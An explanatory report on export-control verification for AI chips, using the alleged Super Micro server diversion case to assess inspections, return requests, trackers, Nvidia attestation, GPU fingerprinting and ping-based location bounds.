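In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The following account relies on descriptions of the indictment in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* and in press reports, and most of it remains allegation.

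Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Because the $2.5 billion figure counts purchases, it is the most the group could have diverted from these orders.

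As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team became wary, put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, recounts from the indictment that Sun once gave an auditor photographs and videos of the servers while the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

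The servers in those pictures were allegedly non-working replicas. Prosecutors say the group staged thousands of them at the places where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases, including a rented warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025. The group allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker unpacking replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the replicas back into Super Micro boxes.

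According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant then posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports the allegation that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer about servers that were already in China. Prosecutors say the staging was meant to pass the inspection, and they brought charges about three months later.

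Sun first pleaded not guilty, but on 8 October 2026 he admitted four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Rubenfeld (2026) in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw and Chang.

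Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct violated its policies, and later said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that the company's cooperation had been limited, which the company disputes.

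If the allegations are accurate, switching on a single replica would have exposed the fraud, while reading stickers would have missed it however many units the inspector sampled. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, check labels for tampering, and compare the people they meet with the credentials the company submitted in advance. Powering up a few of the chips and verifying their identities cryptographically would be a stronger check. Finding the servers boxed in a warehouse should also have raised questions, since a company that buys costly servers to use them has little reason to store them.

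Even so, a "high" rating for on-site inspection is defensible. To prepare for one visit, the group allegedly had to obtain replicas, rent space and send people to relabel everything, and the preparations left video evidence. But the rating depends on the inspector handling the equipment, which takes more time and skill than reading labels.

### Inspection by video

Remote video inspections would let inspectors check a data center without traveling to it. Avellar and Grunewald propose fixed cameras that stream from the site to BIS or an auditor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material this way, using cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remotely controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands.

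Each data-center camera would hold a cryptographic credential that proves which device the footage comes from. Another camera would keep it in view and record anyone who tampered with it. The main threat is a synthetic feed that shows a compliant facility in place of the real one. To counter this, the auditor would control the encrypted stream and ask staff for unscripted actions. Laser scanners around the racks could detect movement independently of the cameras, so a forger would have to fake two kinds of signal at once. Suitable equipment may be hard to find. The IAEA's cameras are not commercially available, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best off-the-shelf model they found stamps its footage with a time and place.

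In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where it goes. The auditor might ask the employee to show the outside of the building, open a particular server, or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. This is much better than the pictures Sun allegedly provided, because the inspected company can't choose or prepare the shots. Yet a good replica may look real on camera, and the auditor can't touch it. Inside, a server hall in Malaysia may also look much like one in Shenzhen, so the auditor has to rely on exterior shots and signed location data in the video.

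Another weakness of all inspections, in person or by video, is that they cover only the sites that companies have declared. Avellar and Grunewald point to the IAEA's early safeguards, which concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Diverted chips are likewise at undeclared sites. Inspectors can show that the chips are missing from the authorized site, but they need other evidence of where the chips went.

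### Random return requests

BIS could have owners send in chips instead of inspecting them on site. BIS or an auditor would draw serial numbers at random from the registry, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the requested chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. Staff there would check it against the records and send it back. A late, missing or altered chip would trigger an investigation or an on-site inspection.

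A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request went out, but the deadline alone doesn't guarantee this, since a flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, to make it harder to ship from an unauthorized location. A smuggler could still carry one chip into Malaysia and hand it to the courier there, but retrieving dozens at once from working servers in China would be much harder.

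The sampling formula also applies to return requests, as the Megaspeed dispute illustrates. If about 50,000 of the company's 136,000 imported GPUs were in China, return requests for ten randomly chosen chips would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The requests could also have helped test the innocent explanation, because Megaspeed could have returned a chip from a Malaysian warehouse on time.

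The burden on owners would be small, since data centers already remove and replace failed chips and BIS could lend substitutes from a reserve stock. Embassies would have more to do because they would need secure storage, intake procedures and staff who can recognize a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

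They rate the method as highly effective, and the reasoning is sound because officials physically receive the hardware. But no export authority has tried it, and it depends on a registry that does not exist. It also checks only possession, so, like an inspection, it would not detect a rental.

### Chips in transit

Most of these methods work best once a chip is in a data center, but Hao Global's first order left the country on 25 November 2024, 13 days after Hsu inspected it. A chip is switched off during shipping and storage, so it can't answer a landmark server, a trusted computer that would time its reply. Investigators have the carrier's records, which show a box's movements and declared contents. If someone repacks the goods in unmarked boxes, as Company-1 allegedly did, investigators may be unable to trace them further.

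US authorities have reportedly tried to fill this gap by hiding location trackers in some shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* relates that Reuters reported the practice in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of it. The authorities used trackers only for selected shipments under investigation, and Reuters could not determine how many shipments or which agencies were involved. Dell said it was unaware of any government trackers in its shipments. Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, which leaves open whether someone else put them in a shipment.

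According to Reason, agents need either a warrant or the company's consent to place a tracker. That suits a criminal investigation with a suspect, but not routine monitoring of every export. A tracker can show investigators the route and the delivery address while the goods are moving, which none of the other methods can do. However, it reports only its own position, so a tracker in the outer packaging would stay behind when a smuggler repacked the server. A tracker inside the server would work only until someone found it or its battery ran out.

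### Who would do the checking

BIS has too few resources to inspect sites routinely. Avellar and Grunewald attribute its difficulties in verifying exports largely to a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, to cover all of its work, not only AI chips. That is less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say went from Company-1 to China in a few weeks of 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this budget would not fully solve the problem, so they favor methods that don't require a large increase in government staff.

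One proposal is for BIS to accredit private auditors, who could check documents, conduct inspections and select the samples for return requests. No such accreditation exists yet. Accreditation would provide more inspectors without expanding the government's payroll, and BIS could make an audit a condition of export.

Private auditors would need safeguards against influence from the companies they inspect. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer had ordered audits, but the defendants allegedly got around them with a friendly auditor and paid entertainment. In the Operation Gatekeeper cases, prosecutors say that inspections were shams and that an executive told the inspectors not to reveal that the chips were going to China. If BIS could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, the auditor would have something to lose by cooperating with a diverter. Who chose and paid the auditor would matter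 at least as much, because an auditor who relies on the inspected company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

Even with private help, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports and for sites where a cheaper check had found an anomaly. They would rely on the chips for continuous checking, since chips can identify themselves over a network once an operator switches them on.

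## Proving which chip is answering

Any computer can answer a message sent over the internet. If an operator shipped an H100 from Malaysia to Shenzhen and left an ordinary server to answer in its place, a prompt reply would still make the chip appear to be in Malaysia. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) calls the substitute a decoy.

The operator can program a decoy to repeat the real chip's serial number, so asking for the number would not expose the decoy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, therefore recommends that location checks use a cryptographic challenge that only the right chip should be able to answer (*Location Verification for AI Chips*, 2024).

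In some designs, the chip times replies from servers at known places. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the owner of a private data center could impersonate those servers, and the timings would then wrongly place the chip near the real ones. To prevent this, the chip has to authenticate the servers too.

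### How attestation works

Attestation relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The private key makes signatures, and the public key checks them. Knowing the public key does not help anyone forge a signature. For an Nvidia chip, the process has five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private key into the chip, a different one for each chip. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, to the host server or to its own firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it).
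2. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate is a statement, signed with a key of Nvidia's own, that this public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
3. The verifier, which could be BIS, Nvidia or a customer, sends the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip combines the nonce with measurements of its firmware and settings, and signs the result.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia runs an online service that does this.

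If $n$ is the nonce, $m$ the measurements, $k$ the private key and $K$ the public key, the chip computes a signature $s$ and the verifier tests it:

$$s = \text{Sign}_k(n, m) \qquad \text{Verify}_K(n, m, s) = \text{true}$$

The test fails if anyone has changed $n$ or $m$ since the chip signed them.

Without the nonce, an operator could record a signed reply in Malaysia, ship the chip to Shenzhen, and play back the recording whenever someone asked, because the old signature would still be valid. If each challenge includes a fresh nonce, the recording is useless because it contains the wrong number. The operator can't collect replies in advance without guessing which numbers will come, so a matching nonce proves that the signature is newer than the challenge.

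The certificate check also needs protection against replay. Nvidia can revoke a certificate, so the verifier checks with a server that it is still valid. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which documents the results of verification, includes a test that the server's response carries the right nonce. Without this test, someone could replay a response from before the certificate was revoked.

However, a nonce does not stop anyone from forwarding the challenge. Software on the host server receives the challenge and passes it to the GPU, so a dishonest operator could have a server in Malaysia forward it to the chip in Shenzhen and send back a valid reply. Only the extra time would reveal the forwarding, so a location check also times the reply.

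### What a valid reply proves

The main results in Nvidia's documentation are these:

| Result | What it tells the verifier |
|---|---|
| Nonce match | The reply answers this challenge, not an earlier one |
| Certificate status | Nvidia certified the key and has not revoked the certificate |
| Signature check | The holder of the private key signed this report |
| Model and device identifier | Which kind of chip it is, and which individual chip |
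| Measurement comparison | Whether the firmware and driver match Nvidia's reference values |
| Secure boot and debug status | Whether these features are on or off |

By itself, a valid signature proves only that whoever replied could use the private key. It also proves that a particular chip replied if the key has never left that chip.

None of the results shows where the chip is, who owns or rents it, or what it is used for. Its use can't be inferred from the measurements either, because a bank and a model developer can run the same firmware and driver. Attestation of a tenant's own program is separate and also involves the server's main processor.

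To find the owner, BIS would have to look up the device identifier in a registry like the one Avellar and Grunewald propose. IAPS expects that combining a registry with location checks would make faking locations on a large scale substantially harder.

A failed check can have an innocent cause. The certificate may have expired, or the verifier may have been unable to fetch the reference values for the chip's driver. If no reply arrives, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may just be switched off for repairs.

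### Which Nvidia chips support it

Nvidia added the necessary hardware gradually. According to Nvidia's account of the H100's security features, its chips have authenticated their firmware since the V100. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, introduced attested startup and an "on-die root of trust", the part of the chip on which all the later checks depend. By that account, the A100, from the earlier Ampere generation, lacks the hardware for the process above. Nvidia's documentation is not entirely consistent, because *GPU Claims* still describes a test that the architecture is "either AMPERE or HOPPER" and omits the newer Blackwell chips.

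Nvidia built attestation into Hopper as part of confidential computing, a mode that hides a tenant's data and code from the server's operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that Hopper and Blackwell both support this mode, but only alongside Intel or AMD processors with matching features. The attestation procedure for a single GPU is the same in both generations, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

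Nvidia also offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centers, but only for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Nvidia's setup guide for the service, *DEB Installation*, adds that it works only on systems that are not in confidential-computing mode.

| Generation | Examples | Attestation in confidential-computing mode | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
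|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | No | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No, monitoring only |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | | Not covered in the 2025 white paper | Yes |

The H100s and H200s in the Operation Gatekeeper cases could therefore have proved their identity, but only on a server with the right processor and with confidential computing switched on. An operator whose tenants don't need confidentiality may have little reason to use this mode. It also reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5 percent when Nvidia ran a large language model on B300s.

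### If someone copies the key

Confidential computing protects a tenant from a curious operator or a hacker. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it addresses threats including software attacks and basic physical attacks, but they put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. That limit may be reasonable for a cloud service. But in export control, the suspect owns the chip and can keep it in a laboratory for months without anyone noticing.

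Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering, in a discussion of discarded hardware, that someone who extracted a chip's secret identifiers "theoretically could spoof a CPU or a GPU". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, a problem that still needs research. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how researchers showed in 2025 that physical access could expose attestation keys on Intel servers, although this does not establish that anyone can do the same to an Nvidia GPU.

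A decoy in Malaysia with a copy of an H100's key could sign every fresh challenge. The certificate would be genuine, the nonce would match, and the reply would arrive on time because the decoy would be in Malaysia. Meanwhile, the H100 could be running in Shenzhen with no connection to any verifier. Nvidia could revoke the certificate, but only after finding out about the copy, and the replies would contain no sign of it.

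Each chip has its own key, so copying one key hides only one chip. To hide 480 chips, the most that Hao Global's order could have contained, a smuggler would need to copy 480 keys while leaving the chips working. At about $22,500 a chip, this would be worthwhile only if the copying method were fairly cheap and reliable, and it is unclear whether such a method exists for the H100. A leak of the key that Nvidia uses to sign certificates would be much worse, because anyone who had it could certify false keys for any number of chips.

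### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose to identify a GPU by how it behaves, so that there is no stored key to copy. Chips of the same model have small physical differences from manufacturing. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022), a study of how websites could track their visitors, had already used slight variations in speed to tell nominally identical GPUs apart.

A data-center GPU contains many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors. Tee and Happel's program makes these units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. Each unit records the values it reads, which depend on the order in which the units reach the counter. That order varies from chip to chip, and the combined record is the fingerprint. A number called the seed controls which threads (separate strands of the program) take part and how long each one waits. A new seed produces a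 new fingerprint, so the seed prevents replays as a nonce does.

Before a chip is sold, the maker would run the program with many seeds and store the results. Later, a trusted server would send the chip one of those seeds and compare the new fingerprint with the stored one. Tee and Happel measure the distance between two fingerprints $a$ and $b$ by adding up the differences between their entries:

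$$d(a, b) = \sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

The researchers tested the method on 24 H200s rented from the cloud provider vast.ai. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registration and two as later checks. The registered fingerprint closest to each check came from the right chip 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 97.3 to 99.5). Using the better match from two check runs raised accuracy to 100 percent (98.5 to 100). Guessing would have been right about 4 percent of the time.

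These are good results for a program that needs no new hardware, but 24 chips are too few to show how it would perform across millions. The method could confuse any pair of chips, and there are 276 pairs among 24 chips but about 500 billion among a million. If one pair in a million had matching fingerprints by chance, a test on 276 pairs would almost certainly find no matches, but each chip in a population of a million would match about one other chip on average.

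A location check would be easier in one respect, because the server would only have to compare the fingerprint with the expected chip's record instead of searching the whole registry. The check would still need a limit on how far a fingerprint may differ from the stored one. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot between runs, so a strict limit would reject some honest owners, while a loose one might accept a decoy. An error rate of 1.5 percent, which is within the interval for the better-of-two result, would mean 15,000 errors in one round of checks on a million chips.

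Tee and Happel have also not yet established whether a fingerprint lasts. Registration happens before the sale, so the fingerprint has to survive shipping, restarts, changes in temperature and years of heavy use. If fingerprints drifted, honest owners would fail the check, unless the maker could predict the drift or had recorded the chip's fingerprint under a range of conditions.

The experiment did not include anyone trying to cheat, as a smuggler would. The method is secure only if an attacker without the chip cannot simulate or predict its fingerprint in time, even with the program's code and other chips' answers to the same seed. The attacker must also be unable to make the program run faster. A 1 percent speedup on a 2.9-second run would save 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal in optical fiber to travel about 2,900 kilometers and back. That is more than the distance from Kuala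 Lumpur to Shenzhen.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones could still be caught by a new one. The maker would have to run these reserve programs on every chip before selling it, because afterwards there would be no trusted result for comparison. This would add to registration, which would already occupy each chip for about 100 minutes, assuming eight runs per seed and enough seeds for a weekly check over five years.

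Fingerprints could also supplement keys. If a verifier asked for both a signature and a fingerprint, an attacker who had copied the key would still need the chip or a convincing simulation of it. Occasional fingerprint errors would do less harm here, because a valid signature with the wrong fingerprint could lead to an inspection rather than an accusation.

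## Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

Ping-based location verification works out the farthest a chip could be from a landmark server. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and times the signed reply. The signature doesn't show where the chip is, but the reply can't arrive before a signal has had time to reach the chip and return, so the delay limits the possible distance.

Signal delay locates a chip much less precisely than Apple's Find My locates a lost phone, though El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the two. One landmark gives only a maximum distance, so the chip could be anywhere in a circle around it, and that circle often covers parts of several countries.

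### The distance bound

The landmark times the whole round trip because that requires only its own clock. Timing one leg would also require an accurate clock at the chip, where the owner could tamper with it.

Let $t$ be the round-trip time in milliseconds, $p$ the time the chip spends preparing its reply, and $c$ the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The signal travels for $t - p$ milliseconds and covers the distance $d$ twice. Since it can't go faster than $c$,

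$$2d \le c\,(t - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \le \frac{c\,(t - p)}{2}$$

Each millisecond of travel therefore allows a distance of 150 km.

A verifier who subtracts processing time must not overestimate it. If the verifier allows 3 milliseconds for the signature but the owner finds a way to produce it in 1, the signal has 2 more milliseconds for the round trip, and the chip could be up to 300 km outside the calculated circle. The safe choice is to subtract only a minimum that the owner can't reduce, or nothing at all. Subtracting nothing makes the circle larger than necessary, but it still contains the chip.

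### Which speed to assume

Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its vacuum speed, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to a distance of at most about 100 km through fiber, compared with 150 km in a vacuum. IAPS uses the fiber figure in its examples, and most internet traffic goes through fiber. But a system that has to withstand a dishonest owner should use the vacuum figure, which no link can beat, because the owner controls part of the path. Radio and laser links carry signals at close to vacuum speed. IAPS thinks a determined adversary could plausibly use them to beat fiber, although switching between fiber and radio takes time and the effort would be large.

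With the vacuum speed, more chips fail the test despite being where they should be. A signal through perfectly straight fiber takes one millisecond to reach a chip 100 km away and return, but at the vacuum speed it could have reached a chip 150 km away and returned in that time. The circle's radius is at least one and a half times the chip's real distance, so a landmark can show that a chip on ordinary fiber is outside China only if the chip is less than two-thirds as far from the landmark as the nearest Chinese territory is.

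Real connections are slower than straight fiber. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS estimated that checks based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to confirm a permitted location in more than half of the cases where they should.

One compromise would be to calculate both distances. If the larger circle excludes China, the chip is elsewhere, provided its key and the landmark are sound. If only the smaller circle excludes China, the chip could still be there, but its owner would need a link faster than fiber, which few smugglers are likely to have.

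### Three replies

The table shows the calculation for three replies, with no processing time subtracted. The distances to China are approximate and leave out disputed islands in the South China Sea.

| Landmark | Round trip | Farthest at vacuum speed | Farthest at fiber speed | Nearest part of China | Rules out China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km | 1,900 km (Hainan) | Yes |
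| Kuala Lumpur | 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | 1,900 km (Hainan) | No |
| Hanoi | 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | 140 km (land border) | No |

The 6 ms reply rules out China by a wide margin, since any reply to Kuala Lumpur in less than about 12.5 ms would do so. It also rules out a server in Malaysia forwarding challenges to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because the forwarded signal would need at least 17 ms for the round trip at vacuum speed and about 25 ms in fiber. The reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, though, because the circle also includes Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand.

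If the reply takes 30 ms, the circle extends past Beijing. It also includes Kuala Lumpur, so the chip could be in the same building as the landmark there, with a slow connection.

Near Hanoi, even a fast reply may not rule out China because the border is so close. Assuming the signal could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply would have to arrive within about 0.9 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign it. On straight fiber, only chips within about 90 km of the landmark could reply that quickly. BIS would need a landmark in almost every city with a data center, or some other kind of check.

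### Why a slow reply proves little

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". An owner can delay a reply indefinitely but can't send it before the challenge arrives, because the chip has to sign the challenge's random number. A fast authenticated reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near. Erich Grunewald makes the same point in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, saying that for a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia, the delay lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away".

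A slow reply has many possible causes, most of them innocent, such as network congestion. Internet traffic also rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a route from Moscow to a server in New York that passes through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart, but the signal travels 11,050 km. IAPS also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. If signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a reply that takes more than about 133 ms can't rule out any location on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

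IAPS suggests a time limit for replies. If a chip misses the limit, the verifier concludes only that it can't rule out a restricted location, and someone has to find out why the reply was slow. If BIS instead treated every slow reply as a violation, it would accuse honest owners who have poor connections.

Slow replies can still be useful leads. If a chip has replied in 3 ms for a year and suddenly takes 40 ms, the owner may have moved it, or the data center may have changed its internet provider. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that an owner who deliberately slowed the replies would produce a suspiciously large range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which could alert regulators. How suspicious a slow reply is depends on what is normal for the site. A 40 ms reply would be odd if every other chip in the building replied in 3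 ms, but would mean little where most chips reply slowly without any tampering.

### The Japan and China case

A 2024 IAPS case study by Brass and Aarne applies the method to two imaginary chips, using real ping times between data centers. In the scenario, a Japanese company buys both chips, installs one in Tokyo, and resells the other to a restricted company in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka.

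The first and third rows below are from the case study. The other two are calculations from its measurements and from the map.

| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| One-way time to Osaka | 4.665 ms | 24.24 ms |
| Real distance from Osaka | about 400 km | about 1,360 km |
| Farthest at fiber speed | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Farthest at vacuum speed | about 1,400 km | about 7,270 km |

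These are one-way times, so the study multiplies them by the full 200 km per millisecond that light travels in fiber. It concludes that the Tokyo chip is too close to Osaka to plausibly be in China, and that the Shanghai chip needs further investigation. North Korea is inside the smaller circle, but according to the study, its internet connections are too poor for a reply that fast.

The margin for the Tokyo chip is less than 30 km, because the circle extends 933 km from Osaka and the nearest point in China, the eastern tip of Jilin province, is about 960 km away. At vacuum speed, the circle would include that point and even Shanghai, so the chip would fail the stricter test even though it is in Tokyo.

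A landmark in Tokyo would solve this, but the study assumes there isn't one. Tokyo is about 1,080 km from the same part of Jilin, so any reply within about 7 ms would rule out China even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Tokyo should easily reply within that time. The study therefore supports the method, but it also shows that a landmark several hundred kilometers away may be too far for a rule that assumes an uncooperative owner.

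### Several landmarks

When several landmarks time the same chip, the chip has to be inside every circle. A 6 ms reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gives a radius of 600 km at fiber speed, which includes Singapore. If the same chip answers a landmark in Bangkok in 13 ms, the second radius is 1,300 km. Singapore is about 1,430 km from Bangkok, so the second reply rules it out. At vacuum speed, the Bangkok circle would grow to 1,950 km and Singapore would be possible again.

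An additional landmark doesn't narrow the estimate if its circle completely contains another landmark's circle. Landmarks are most useful close to the chip or in several directions around it.

Each landmark should also time several replies and keep the fastest. Congestion can only add delay, so the fastest reply gives the tightest bound on the chip's distance. A later implementation plan from IAPS calls for about 20 measurements per landmark, repeating the whole procedure over hours or days, and flagging a chip only if suspicious results persist.

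Locating a chip that could be anywhere takes a dense network of landmarks, but confirming that it is outside a restricted country takes far fewer. IAPS thinks several dozen would be enough worldwide. The Americas, Africa and Australia are far from China and Russia, so a few landmarks per continent would be sufficient there. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city or subregion.

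Alpay and Alpay tested the idea on rented GPUs, using the speed of signals in fiber. Their first attempt placed a machine only to within a continent. Thirty measurement points responded, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test correctly accepted the claimed site in Sofia and rejected 9 of 11 false locations, but it also accepted Reykjavik.

RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measurement devices around the world, gave much better results. For a B200, 169 devices responded. The researchers discarded one because its time was impossibly short for its registered position, presumably because the registration was wrong. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device measured 0.79 ms, which gives a radius of 79 km. For an older V100, the nearest useful device gave a radius of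 298 km, and the final result was also looser, at 270 km.

These results show how much landmark density matters, but the devices timed the server's network connection, not a signed reply from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay identify the GPU by measuring how quickly its parts read from memory. They argue that the two measurements together would expose a server answering for a chip located elsewhere. But a full memory measurement took about 2.5 seconds on the B200, so it can't be part of a reply that arrives in a fraction of a millisecond. If the owner is uncooperative, a delay check still has to time something that only the chip could produce.

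### Calibrated distances

Researchers can get tighter estimates by measuring actual internet delays between landmarks. The landmarks ping each other, and since their positions are known, each measurement pairs a delay with a real distance. In the plan from IAPS, the verifier draws a curve with about 95 percent of these points below it and uses the curve to convert a chip's delay into a maximum distance. O'Gara and colleagues describe another method, which uses each landmark's past data to calculate how likely the chip is to be in each location and picks the most likely one. Internet providers could help by supplying maps of their networks.

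A calibrated estimate is statistical and lacks the certainty of the physical bound. About one in twenty of the landmarks' own measurements came from farther away than the 95 percent curve allows. A dishonest owner could outdo those measurements with a private fiber line that avoids the public internet's detours. Calibration is useful for noticing which chips deserve attention, but a verifier who wants to state that a chip can't be in China needs the vacuum figure.

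### If a landmark lies

The analysis so far assumes that the landmarks report accurate delays. An attacker who controls a landmark can make a distant chip seem near by having the landmark report a false delay, even one too short to be physically possible. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the landmarks was enough to move the estimated location by about 700 km.

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that tolerates some dishonest landmarks. It was designed for blockchain networks, whose members can earn rewards for being in particular places and so have a reason to lie. The "B" stands for Byzantine, the computer science term for participants who may deviate from the rules in any way.

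A node first claims a location, and each landmark times the node's signed replies. The protocol uses each landmark's delay to calculate how far the node could be from the claimed place in every compass direction. If all landmarks were honest, the smallest figure in each direction would be the best one to use. Because some may be dishonest, the protocol discards as many of the smallest figures as there could be dishonest landmarks and uses the next one.

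Suppose 10 landmarks take part and at most 2 are dishonest. For one direction, the three smallest figures are 40, 60 and 210 km. The protocol discards the first two and uses 210. At least one of the three figures must come from an honest landmark, and the node can't be farther away than that figure, so 210 km is a safe limit. When every landmark is honest, the result is looser than necessary, because the protocol has discarded its two best measurements. The protocol repeats the calculation in every direction and reports the largest result as the node's uncertainty.

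With 450 landmarks, the uncertainty was below 100 km for about 45 percent of honest nodes and below 1,000 km for about 95 percent. For a chip reported to be in Kuala Lumpur, an uncertainty of 1,000 km would still rule out China. For one reported to be in Hanoi, the uncertainty would have to be less than about 140 km, which many honest chips might not achieve.

The guarantee has two limits that matter for export controls. The protocol uses a calibrated curve to convert delays to distances, so it has the same weakness as the curve against unusually fast private links. Sheng and colleagues also assume that dishonest landmarks are scattered at random. A government hiding chips would more likely attack the landmarks nearest the chips, and IAPS warns that servers inside or close to a hostile country are the easiest to attack. This risk is lower for a check on chips in Malaysia, because it needs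 landmarks there rather than in China.

### Why not GPS or an address lookup?

GPS is typically accurate to 3 to 100 meters, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for signal delay, according to IAPS. But a GPS receiver reports a position it calculates itself, and the owner controls the receiver's surroundings. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so someone with inexpensive equipment can imitate them. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin once used false signals to steer a yacht off course, and its instruments gave no warning. Satellite signals also penetrate data centers poorly, and AI chips have no antennas.

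Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast authenticated signals that are harder to forge. The IAPS plan suggests them as a supplement for data centers near borders, where delay is least useful. The owner would have to install an antenna. The signal would show only the antenna's location, so the verifier would still need evidence that the chip was beside it.

Address lookup, which Lava used in its scan, costs almost nothing and doesn't require the chip to take part. But an owner can falsify the result with a proxy or a VPN, and The Vanguard USA reports that Lava warned the method "is not definitive".

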